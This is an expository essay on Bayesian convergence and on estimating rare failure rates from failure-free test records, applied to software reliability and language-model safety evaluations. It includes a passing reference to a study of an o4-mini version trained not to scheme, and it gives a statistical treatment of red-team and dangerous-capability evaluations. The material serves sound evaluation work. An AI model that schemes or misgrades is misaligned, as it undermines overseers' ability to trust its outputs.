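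Such records are typical because, in the game, the second player can always append enough successes to raise the credence above one half and then a failure to bring it down. But the prior gives them probability zero. If the system keeps failing half the time, the run of successes needed after a failure on trial *m* has a probability of at most about 2/*m*². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with chance 1 only finitely many such runs occur.

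Changing the prior does not remove the difficulty. Belot proves that on questions of this kind every prior fails on infinitely many records, and that any finite record can continue into one of them. If the failing records are few enough to list, an assessor can give them a little credence, though the new prior will fail on infinitely many others. Non-Bayesian methods face the same limits, but their users can say that a method suits the problem and might still fail in the long run. A Bayesian with a countably additive prior must give that possibility zero credence.

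Belot finds it strange to reply that rationality forbids open-minded priors here. He gives the example of someone who records, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet, and who thinks the motion is probably chaotic but possibly periodic. Chaotic motion can look periodic for long stretches, and a periodic pattern could be very complicated, so it is hard to see why some finite record must settle which kind of motion it is.

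A related problem affects every prior, open-minded or not. Suppose that each day a forecaster announces the probability of snow tomorrow. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesian forecasters are certain that their average error will tend to zero, both over the days on which they call snow at least 50% likely and over the rest. Yet for any such forecaster, this convergence fails on a typical weather record. It fails, for example, if it snows whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise.

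### Dropping countable additivity

Doob's theorem assumes that credences are countably additive, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the subjective theory of probability, required this only for finite lists, a weaker condition called finite additivity. Finite additivity permits a lottery over all the whole numbers in which each number has probability zero, even though some number is certain to win.

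Adam Elga used this freedom in a 2016 reply to Belot. A prior for failure rates illustrates how. On hypothesis A, a system fails on 1% of requests up to some trial *N* and on 10% afterwards. On hypothesis B, it fails on 10% up to trial *N* and on 1% afterwards. The assessor treats *N* as the winning number in the infinite lottery, and so is always certain that trial *N* is still to come. While the record shows 1% failures, the assessor's credence moves towards A, and so towards a long-run rate of 10%. If A is true, the trials eventually pass *N* and the failure rate in the record rises towards 10%. The assessor then becomes certain of B, and so of a long-run rate of 1%. If B is true, the assessor ends up certain of A. The prior therefore assigns probability 1 to the assessor ending up wrong.

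In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020) call credences deceptive when they converge to certainty in a false answer. They find that deception has probability 1 in Elga's example, where the question is whether a frequency settles at 0.9.

Elga's reply shows that someone can be coherent in de Finetti's sense without being certain of convergence. This does little to help an assessor with a Beta prior, because that prior is countably additive. It is also unclear whether Elga's alternative is humble. Gong and colleagues point out that a person's decisions depend on their current credence in the hypothesis. Someone who gave a high prior probability to being deceived will still act on a false certainty exactly as they would on a true one.

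### Infinite records as idealisations

Nobody observes an infinite record, but Huttegger's *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* treats such records as useful idealisations of long finite ones when nobody can say in advance how many trials there will be. If a prior gives every finite record some credence, every finite record is the beginning of some infinite records on which the prior converges to the truth and others on which it fails, so no amount of data could show an assessor which kind they are facing.

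Huttegger makes this precise with a construction that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1948. It treats two events as the same if they differ only by a set of records to which the prior gives probability zero. The set of records on which convergence fails then counts as the impossible event, so convergence holds without exception. Huttegger anticipates the objection that this hides the failures, and replies that the aim is to remove distinctions that no one could draw from a finite set of observations.

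That answer is only partly convincing. The construction removes whatever has probability zero, not whatever finite data cannot distinguish. With the open-minded prior above, "the failures will stop" and "the failures will not stop" each have probability one half, so they remain distinct events, although no finite record decides between them. Which events merge also depends on the prior, as Huttegger acknowledges, so two assessors can disagree about which failures to ignore.

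The appeal to finite records is stronger when it comes with a finite guarantee. After the failure on trial 999, the odds that the failures will stop are 1 to 1,000. If the system keeps failing half the time, the chance that these odds ever return to even is at most 1 in 1,000, because the expected future odds of a false rival are no higher than its present odds. An assessor can use this bound without taking a view on infinite records, but it depends on the chance of failure staying at one half.

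Huttegger also questions whether open-mindedness is always desirable. No prior can be open-minded about every question, because there are too many infinite records for each to receive positive credence. Someone who treats the trials as i.i.d. and gives some credence to each rational value of the chance, including 0 and 1, will be certain after one success and one failure that the failures will never stop. Huttegger sees nothing wrong with that if the prior was reasonable. It probably was for a coin, but for software that someone may repair, the same prior rules out before the first trial that failures could occur and then stop for good.

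### How much modesty to ask for

In 2018 Jessica Cisewski and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote *Deceptive Credences*, used Belot's standard against the argument by proving that in a typical record the frequency of failure swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. The second player in the game can produce these swings. After *n* trials, the player appends 99*n* failures, which brings the frequency to at least 99%. Appending 99 successes for every trial so far then brings it down to 1% or less, and larger multiples on later turns push it closer to both extremes.

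Anyone required to give probability 1 to every typical property would therefore have to be certain, before seeing any data, that the frequency will never settle. Yet for i.i.d. trials, the chance that it settles is 1. Treating "typical" as a guide to what will happen would make the behaviour of an ordinary coin exceptional, which is a serious objection to treating it that way.

However, Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that Belot never endorsed such a strong condition. They compare the best version of the argument to de Finetti's case against making countable additivity compulsory. De Finetti thought a theory of rationality should not forbid spreading credence evenly over the whole numbers, but he did not think everyone must do so. Similarly, one can object that Bayesianism forbids any credence in a long-run failure, even if one does not think everyone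 ought to have some.

Nielsen and Stewart also propose a standard of "reasonable modesty", which Gong and colleagues examine. A prior meets it if it gives positive probability to failing to converge whenever failure is typical. For example, an assessor can mix two priors, giving 90% weight to an ordinary exchangeable prior and 10% to a merely finitely additive prior that gives probability 1 to every typical property. The assessor then starts with 10% credence that the frequency will swing for ever between the extremes.

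This reservation does not last. The second prior in the mixture singles out one infinite record and gives probability 1 to each of its finite beginnings, but probability zero to the whole record. Once the observed trials depart from that record, credence in endless swinging drops to zero and stays there, even if the frequency will in fact swing for ever. An assessor who started with a 10% probability of being deceived then assigns that possibility no probability at all.

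Gong and colleagues also consider a mixture whose two parts agree on the probability of every finite record. The 10% reservation then never changes, whatever the data. They count this as a fault because the assessor can learn nothing about the hypothesis, but it is arguably an honest attitude to a claim about an infinite limit.

### Deception under an ordinary prior

Deceptive credences also arise under the priors that assessors ordinarily use. Every countably additive exchangeable prior gives probability 1 to the hypothesis that the frequency of failure has a limit. If the prior also gives every finite record positive credence, conditionalising never lowers that certainty. In some infinite records the frequency has no limit, and Gong and colleagues point out that the assessor remains certain on each of them that it has one.

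Suppose a service fails on 1% of requests up to request 1,000, on 5% from there to request 10,000, on 1% from there to request 100,000, and so on, with each stage ending at ten times as many requests as the last. The cumulative failure frequency then swings between about 1.4% and 4.6% indefinitely. After 100,000 requests, an assessor who started with a uniform prior has a posterior centred near 1.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points. After a million requests, the posterior is centred near 4.6% and is even narrower. The centre has moved by almost 90 of the earlier standard deviations, yet the assessor's credence that the frequency has a limit has stayed at 1 throughout.

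On the same record, credence that the long-run frequency lies below 2% comes close to 1 at the end of each good stage and close to 0 at the end of each bad one. An assessor who kept past posteriors could notice these reversals. Past posteriors would not reveal that the certainty that a limit exists is mistaken, because that certainty is the same on this record as on one where it is correct.

An exchangeable prior gives probability zero to the set of records in which the failure frequency has no limit, so these records do not contradict Doob's theorem. The assessor therefore cannot use the theorem as evidence that such a record will not occur.

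### Which records and hypotheses lead to the truth

Doob's theorem does not specify the exceptional set. Recent work describes it with algorithmic randomness, a theory that classifies individual infinite sequences by the computable tests they pass. A prior is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. For such a prior, a Schnorr test is a program that specifies a series of sets of records, where the *n*th set has a computable probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A record is Schnorr random relative to the prior if no Schnorr test has it in every set. For a fair coin, the test whose *n*th set is "the first *n* tosses are heads" shows that the record of all heads is not Schnorr random.

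*Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) considers an assessor who estimates quantities that depend on the whole record. Each quantity is non-negative, can be approximated from below by a program, and has a computable average under the prior. The assessor's estimates converge to the true value for every such quantity exactly when the record is Schnorr random relative to the prior. If the record is not Schnorr random, the estimates of at least one such quantity fail to converge to its true value, though the assessor may not care about that quantity.

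They also ask whether a program could calculate how many observations are enough for a given accuracy. On some Schnorr random records, a program can do this for every quantity in this class. For a wider class of quantities, whose averages need only be finite, they construct a case in which, on every record that yields convergence, at least one quantity converges at a rate no program can compute.

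Huttegger and colleagues offer this as an answer to Belot. The records on which convergence fails are now those that are "atypical from the agent's point of view", rather than an arbitrary set of probability zero. This makes the exceptions much easier to understand, but it does not make the assessor's certainty any safer. The service that alternates between 1% and 5% produces a non-random record relative to any computable exchangeable prior. That classification only reflects the prior's assumption that the frequency settles, and the service may still alternate.

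A companion paper, *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026), applies the approach to chance hypotheses. It shows that under certain conditions the posterior converges on every hypothesis that is itself Schnorr random relative to the prior. Trials with two outcomes and a fixed chance meet these conditions for any computable prior. Freedman's theorem already covers every chance in the prior's support for such trials, so the new result matters more when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

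In that setting, Huttegger and colleagues prove that close to any pair of a prior and a true distribution there is a computable pair for which the posterior converges on every Schnorr random distribution but not on the pair's own true distribution. This is awkward because any distribution that people can write down as a formula, such as Freedman's geometric example, is almost certain to be computable, and a computable distribution is never Schnorr random unless the prior gives it positive probability. The randomness theorem therefore doesn't guarantee convergence on the hypotheses that an assessor is most likely to name.

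### What this means for a failure rate

Belot's argument changes little for someone estimating a single fixed failure rate. If the trials are i.i.d., Freedman's guarantee holds for every chance in the support, however improbable the assessor finds it. The assessor can estimate the rate from a count of failures without answering Belot's hardest questions, about periodicity or whether failures ever stop.

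The dispute matters more for the assumption that there is a fixed rate at all. An assessor with an exchangeable prior is certain of convergence because the prior rules out a frequency that never settles. The theorem is not evidence for that assumption, and more trials do not establish it. With the alternating service, the assessor could discover the mistake by comparing requests 10,001 to 100,000, where 1% fail, with the next 900,000, where 5% fail. But the order of the results doesn't matter under an exchangeable prior, so the comparison can change the assessor's credences only if the prior already gave some credence to a changing rate, or if the assessor is willing to abandon that prior.

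## What a record without failures shows about rare failures

Even when the chance of failure is fixed, an assessor needs observed failures to learn it from a count. When failures are rare, testing usually produces a clean record, a run of trials with no observed failure. For example, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained not to scheme showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. How much such a record should change the assessor's credence depends on how rare the failures are and what the assessor believed beforehand.

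### The likelihood of a clean record

If the trials are i.i.d. with chance of failure *p*, the probability of *n* successes in a row is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

The probability of seeing no failures in 2,800 trials is less than one in a trillion if the failure rate is 1%, about 6% if it is 0.1%, 76% if it is 0.01% and 97% if it is 0.001%. Such a record practically rules out a rate of 1%, but it multiplies the odds of 0.01% against 0.001% by only 0.78. In general, *n* trials without a failure provide strong evidence against rates well above 1/*n* but almost no evidence for choosing among rates well below it.

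Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. If the true failure rate were higher than this, the chance of at least one failure in *n* trials would be above 95%. The 3/*n* approximation is called the "rule of three", and the statistician James Hanley published it with Abby Lippman-Hand in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who may otherwise take a short series of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe. For the 2,800 runs, the upper bound is about 0.11%.

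Interpreting the 95% as a credence requires a prior, which the rule does not include. If the prior is uniform, the posterior is Beta(1, *n* + 1), which gives credence 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁺¹ to a failure rate below *b*. This credence reaches 95% at almost the same bound as the rule's, but other priors give different bounds.

Adding bounds of this kind gives too pessimistic a bound on the total. Suppose a service fails whenever any of ten components fails, and each component has passed 1,000 trials. The ten bounds add up to 3%, but the rates are unlikely to all be close to their upper bounds. With independent uniform priors, the 95% bound on the sum of the rates is about 1.6%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this compounding pessimism. The opposite mistake is to make many separate claims at 95% confidence and forget that some are likely to be false. In *When Can We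 Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi correct for this when an evaluator tests a model for several dangerous capabilities at once. With twenty capabilities, their simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error by twenty, which raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 6/*n*. They also find that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability used too few trials to support the policy claims that accompany them.

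A clean record also supports a prediction. Starting from a uniform prior, the credence that *m* further trials will all succeed after *n* successes is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^m\,(n+1)(1-\theta)^n\,d\theta = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

When *m* equals *n*, the probability that *n* clean runs will be followed by *m* more is barely more than one half. After 2,800 clean runs, the assessor should be 99% confident that the next 28 will be clean, but only about 50% confident that the next 2,800 will be.

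This makes very low failure rates hard to establish by testing. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* mentions a requirement that civil transport aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, though the requirement formally excludes software faults. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets that standard would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

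### How much the prior matters

After *n* trials without a failure, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior on the failure rate gives a posterior mean of *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*), which is close to *a*/*n* when *n* is large. The numerator comes entirely from the prior. After 1,000 clean trials, the uniform prior, with *a* = 1, gives an expected failure rate of about 0.1%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which statisticians also use to represent ignorance, gives 0.05%, and Beta(0.1, 0.1) gives 0.01%. Over a million uses, the expected number of failures would be about 1,000, 500 or 100, depending on the prior.

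This disagreement persists as clean trials accumulate. All three estimates tend to zero, so they converge in the ordinary sense, but the ratios between them stay almost the same. Failures would bring the estimates together, because their number would soon outweigh *a*.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that an assessor should put all the available information into the prior and use the whole posterior. It warns that choosing an uninformative prior or a 95% upper bound to be cautious can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose an old system is known to fail on 2% of requests and its replacement has passed 100 trials. An assessor who uses the upper bound of 3% for the replacement will keep the old system. But with a uniform prior, the replacement's expected failure rate is just under 1%, and the credence that its failure rate is below 2% is 87%.

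### Credence in a failure rate of zero

Every Beta prior assigns zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, although a simple enough program may contain no faults. Bertolino and Strigini describe a debate over critical software between those who want statistical inference from realistic testing and those who want convincing signs that the program has no defects. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) propose to test a theory that connects these views. According to the theory, compliance with development standards justifies some confidence that the software is free of faults, and this confidence supports a cautious prediction that it will operate without failure.

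Suppose an assessor gives prior credence *c* to a zero rate. A clean record is certain on that hypothesis, so after *n* clean trials the credence becomes

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)\,L_n},$$

where *L*ₙ is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over the non-zero rates, weighted by the assessor's credence in each. With *c* = 10% and the rest spread uniformly, 1,000 clean trials raise the credence in a zero rate to 99.1%. If the rest is instead concentrated on a rate of 0.01%, the same trials raise it only to 10.9%. The large increase comes from the uniform prior, which puts 99% of its credence on rates above 1%, and the record refutes nearly all of these. An assessor who thought from the start that any faults would seldom show has learned very little.

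Whether to give any credence to a zero failure rate depends on the system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow it for a nuclear reactor's protection software, which can be simple enough to be free of faults, but not for self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning. A language model that samples from all possible tokens gives every text a nonzero probability, so a zero rate is credible only if a filter or restricted sampling excludes the failure.

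### Conservative Bayesian inference

When a clean record leaves so much to the prior, an assessor who has to justify a claim to a regulator will want to rely on as little of the prior as possible. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to do this, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few prior beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable posterior that results.

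For example, an assessor can defend 50% credence in a zero failure rate but can't defend any particular distribution of the other 50%. The system passes 1,000 trials, and the assessor wants to know whether it will pass 1,000 more. If the other half of the credence is all on a single rate *p*, and *q* stands for (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, the credence in 1,000 more successes is (1 + *q*²)/(1 + *q*). This is lowest, at 82.8%, when *q* is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.088%. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure in the first 1,000 trials, and a much lower one would be unlikely to cause a failure in the next 1,000. Spreading the other half uniformly over all rates would have given 99.95%, so nearly all of the remaining doubt depends on a choice of distribution that the assessor can't defend.

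Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the general problem for an assessor who can say only how much credence belongs in each of several ranges of failure rates. The worst prior always puts each range's credence on a single point. They then compare how many trials two assessors need to reach 99.01% credence that the next 46 trials will succeed. One assessor uses a full uniform prior, while the other keeps only the credences that this prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000.

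| Failures observed | Total trials, uniform prior | Total trials, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

When a record has no failures, the worst prior requires about ten times as many trials as the uniform prior. Both priors put 99.99% of their credence on failure rates above one in 10,000. The uniform prior spreads that credence over all rates up to 100%, so a few thousand successes rule out most of it. The worst prior puts it all on a rate of about 0.024%, which takes far more successes to rule out.

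The method is only as informative as the beliefs the assessor supplies. If the assessor specifies just two ranges of failure rate and the system fails once, the worst-case credence in future success is zero, however many successes follow. The worst prior puts the lower range's credence on a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out, and the rest on rates close to one. Salako and Muhammad defend this result by arguing that the assessor's stated beliefs do not exclude it.

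Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that, after a repair, it is more cautious to keep the old record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to discard the record and start again. With the uniform prior, starting again requires 4,602 further successes, while keeping one failure on the record requires at least 4,627, even if the failure came at the end of the original series.

The worst prior depends on the record and on the claim, so it may differ between a prediction about the next 46 trials and one about the next 1,000. The result is a lower limit on how confident people with the stated beliefs could be in the claim after conditionalising, and need not match any one person's confidence. The calculation still assumes i.i.d. trials.

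### When trials are correlated

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, relax that assumption. They use a model with two unknowns, the failure rate *x* and the chance *λ* that one failure is immediately followed by another. The likelihood of a clean record is then

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

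If *λ* equals *x*, the trials are independent and the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If *λ* is larger, failures come in bursts. Bursts are rarer than single failures would be at the same failure rate, so a clean record is more likely. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the probability of 1,000 clean trials is 37% if the trials are independent, 61% if *λ* is 0.5 and 90% if *λ* is 0.9. When *λ* is 0.9, a thousand clean trials provide roughly as much evidence about the failure rate as a hundred independent ones.

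If *λ* is 1, the system either always fails or never fails, and a clean record of any length has probability 1 − *x*. A longer clean record can therefore reduce confidence that the failure rate is low. Suppose an assessor wants to show that a system's failure rate is below one in 10,000. They give 75% credence to independent trials with a rate of one in 100,000, 20% to independent trials with a rate just above one in 10,000, and 5% to that same higher rate with *λ* = 1. Their credence in the lower rate rises from 75% to about 90% after 36,000 clean trials, then falls to 85% after 100,000 and 43% after 300,000. By then, independent trials would probably have included a failure even at a rate of one in 100,000, while a clean record would still be almost certain if *λ* were 1.

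Salako and Zhao find the same rise and fall in worst-case confidence for three Beta priors with a mean failure rate of one in 10,000, when the assessor gives 5% credence to positive correlation and 5% to negative. They prove that with a continuous prior over failure rates, any credence in positive correlation eventually drives the worst-case confidence to zero. Credence in negative correlation has no noticeable effect. If the assessor also gives some credence to a zero failure rate, the confidence levels off instead. With 70% credence in a zero rate and 5% in positive correlation, it levels off at about 93%.

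The fall in confidence can be misleading. On the hypothesis with *λ* = 1, a system that has succeeded once will keep succeeding, so being less sure of its failure rate is no reason to doubt the next trial under the same conditions. Salako and Zhao interpret the fall as a warning that the tests may have been unrepresentatively easy or that the checker may have missed failures. The remedy is then to examine the tests, because running more of them would not help. Their companion paper adds that a record with some failures can eventually support more confidence than one without any, because an isolated failure among successes refutes *λ* = 1.

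Tests of language models are often correlated because people write many prompts from one template. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, a set of 520 prompts counts as about 153 independent prompts. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

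Repeated sampling also makes it unclear what counts as a trial. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an old model, 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. As Kaur points out, the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. A user receives a single response, so the relevant failure rate is the rate per response, which cannot be calculated from the published figures.

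### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur's main question is how far a test of a given size could possibly move an assessor. The "evidential ceiling" of a test is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between an elevated and an acceptable failure rate, with a separate ceiling for each direction. For evidence of safety from a fixed set of prompts, a clean record reaches the ceiling. If the elevated rate is *p* and the acceptable rate is *rp*, the clean record multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

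$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}.$$

The widely used AdvBench set has 520 prompts. A record of no failures on that many prompts multiplies the odds of a 0.1% failure rate over a 0.05% rate by 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still have 44% credence in the higher rate.

An assessor needs about −ln *τ*/(*p*(1 − *r*)) clean trials to multiply the odds by *τ* or less. Kaur calculates these numbers for *r* = 0.5.

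| Change in odds towards the lower rate | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The choice of *τ* depends on the prior odds and the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, an assessor who starts with even odds needs evidence that favors safety by a factor of 100 before releasing the model.

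The number of prompts therefore limits how rare a failure can be for a clean record to provide the required evidence about it. With at most 100,000 prompts, *r* = 0.5 and a required factor of two, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer failures, no clean record of that size provides enough evidence, however varied the prompts are. Comparing *p* with a rate of zero would halve the boundary, while *r* = 0.9 would raise it to about 7 in 100,000, because closer rates are harder to tell apart. A stricter standard also raises the boundary, to about 9 in 100,000 for a required factor of 100 with *r* = 0.5.

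Kaur also compares a clean record with a record containing exactly one failure. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, which is stronger evidence than the clean record's 0.77. The two are equally strong when *p* is about

$$\frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

which is 0.133% for 520 prompts and *r* = 0.5. Above that rate the clean record is the stronger evidence. At 0.2%, for instance, it multiplies the odds by 0.59, while one failure multiplies them by 1.19.

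In Kaur's headline example, where the higher rate is 1%, the clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, but both results favour the *lower* rate. About five failures would be expected in 520 prompts at 1%, and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single failure is fewer than expected at either rate. The clean record outweighs a single failure that favours the higher rate only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. If the question is whether the system can fail at all, one reproducible failure practically settles it, while a clean record provides little evidence when failures are rare.

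The formula also applies to skilled testers who adapt their prompts as they go, if each trial is a whole campaign started afresh. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure, when unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, even five unsuccessful campaigns provide less evidence than that one. To use these figures, testers need to know how often their method succeeds against a model that has the dangerous capability, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report this.

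Kaur's calculations use assumed failure rates. A clean record on test prompts bounds the failure rate in use only if those prompts are related in some way to the requests made in use.

### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

An assessor with access to a model's token probabilities or internal activations has more evidence than a count of successes and failures. Three methods published in 2026 use such evidence to estimate failure rates that would take very long to measure by direct sampling.

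Reichherzer and colleagues amplify the failure and then extrapolate back. Their method needs a model before and after a fine-tuning step that made the failure rarer. Let *p*_M(*u*) and *p*_N(*u*) be the probabilities that the earlier and later models give to the next token *u*. The method defines a family of artificial models by

$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\,[\log p_M(u) - \log p_N(u)] - \log Z_\alpha,$$

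where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting *α* to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values push further in the direction away from the fine-tuning, which makes the failure common. The researchers choose a value of *α* by measuring how far the outputs have shifted, which requires no judging of failures. They then judge 1,024 outputs at that value. The failures provide both a rate and a slope, because the token probabilities show how quickly each failing output would become less likely as *α* falls. A straight line on a logarithmic scale leads back to the real models.

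One of their tests used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, fine-tuned to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs usually produce no failures, but at *α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. Across 41 estimates in this and other coding tasks, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000. On longer programs, the worst estimates were about an eighth of the counted rate and five times the counted rate. The method assumes that the line stays straight all the way to the target, but the tests cannot check this at rates too low to count, because each comparison needed at least five directly counted failures. All the tests used the same base model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

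Reweighting the amplified failures by their probability under the real model avoids the straight-line assumption, but it can miss kinds of failure that the amplified model seldom produces. On one task, the reweighted estimate was just over 1% of the rate found by counting failures.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts weighted ensembles from physics. The method generates many responses in parallel, all from the real model, and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies responses in sparsely filled groups and discards some in crowded ones, adjusting the responses' probability weights so that each group's total stays the same. The weights of the failing responses add up to an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under any grouping, though a poor grouping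 makes the estimate noisier.

Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model would continue one prompt with a toxic story. About a million direct samples contained 13 toxic stories, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Their best grouping gave an average of 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The standard deviation across runs was 2.00 in 100,000, so a single run is unreliable. The average has a standard error of about a quarter of its value, so its close agreement with the direct estimate was partly luck. By their own measure, this grouping was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient. For three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates were within 14% to 26% of the direct ones, but these failure rates, between 0.25% and 3.8%, are easy to measure by direct sampling.

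Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion for a much simpler event, which is that the model outputs a particular token. Their models always choose the most probable next token, so the only randomness is in the input. Their method, multilevel splitting, breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For instance, nine successive stages with a one-in-ten chance each give one in a billion. At each stage, the program keeps the internal activations that come closest to producing the token, copies them, and varies the copies at random without letting them fall below the level already reached.

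To vary the copies realistically, the program needs a probability distribution for the activations. Parulekar and Liu fit one that treats the coordinates as independent after rescaling, and the estimates can be biased if it fits badly. They tested models with one, two and four layers on events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about four billion random inputs to find the true values. Their method usually beat the strongest competing method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the competing method did better because it tended to overestimate. Two older methods that search for inputs directly often found none that produced the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero, as people do when they treat the observed failure rate in a record without failures as the true rate.

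## Failure rates that differ between recorded contexts

An assessor who records the context of every trial can learn a separate failure rate for each context. For example, a service might fail on 0.1% of routine requests and 5% of unusual ones. If a log marks each request as routine or unusual, it contains two sequences of trials, each with a fixed chance of failure. The results for a single fixed chance then apply to each sequence separately. The posteriors for the routine and unusual rates converge on 0.1% and 5% respectively, provided that both kinds of request keep arriving and the prior has both values in its support.

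The order in which the contexts occur does not matter, so an assessor who had logged the stages of the service whose failure rate alternated between 1% and 5% would have learned both rates.

### The overall rate depends on the context mix

If a share *w* of requests comes from each context *c*, the overall failure rate is

$$\theta = \sum_c w_c\,\theta_c.$$

If 90% of requests are routine and 10% are unusual, the example service fails on 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, of requests. If the two kinds are equally common, it fails on 2.55%, more than four times as often, although the failure rate in each context is the same as before.

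Suppose the assessor tests 10,000 requests drawn at random from the 90/10 mix, ignores the contexts and counts 59 failures. These trials are i.i.d. with a 0.59% chance of failure, so the posterior converges on that value. Starting from a uniform prior, the assessor has 95% credence that the rate lies between about 0.46% and 0.76%. If the mix in use is 50/50, the true rate is far outside this range, and further tests with the 90/10 mix will only make the assessor more confident in 0.59%.

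In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) regard changes in the operational profile as a major challenge for every safety argument that relies on field tests or past use.

An assessor who has kept the contexts can correct for a known change of mix. Let *q* be a context's share of requests in use, and let *k* and *n* be the failures and trials recorded for it in testing. The reweighted estimate is

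$$\hat\theta_{\text{use}} = \sum_c q_c\,\frac{k_c}{n_c}.$$

This is the same as weighting each test trial by *q*/*p*, where *p* is its context's share of the tests. In the example, each unusual trial has a weight of 5 and each routine trial has a weight of 5/9. With 9 failures in 9,000 routine trials and 50 in 1,000 unusual ones, the estimate for a 50/50 mix is 2.55%.

The correction costs precision. The standard error of the reweighted estimate is

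$$\sqrt{\sum_c q_c^2\,\frac{\theta_c(1-\theta_c)}{n_c}},$$

which comes to 0.35 percentage points, against 0.08 for the overall rate under the test mix. Half of the use now depends on only 1,000 trials. Testing 5,000 requests of each kind would have brought the error down to 0.16 points, and the best division, about 1,270 routine and 8,730 unusual requests, to 0.12. The best test mix is therefore usually different from the mix in use, because contexts with higher failure rates need more trials.

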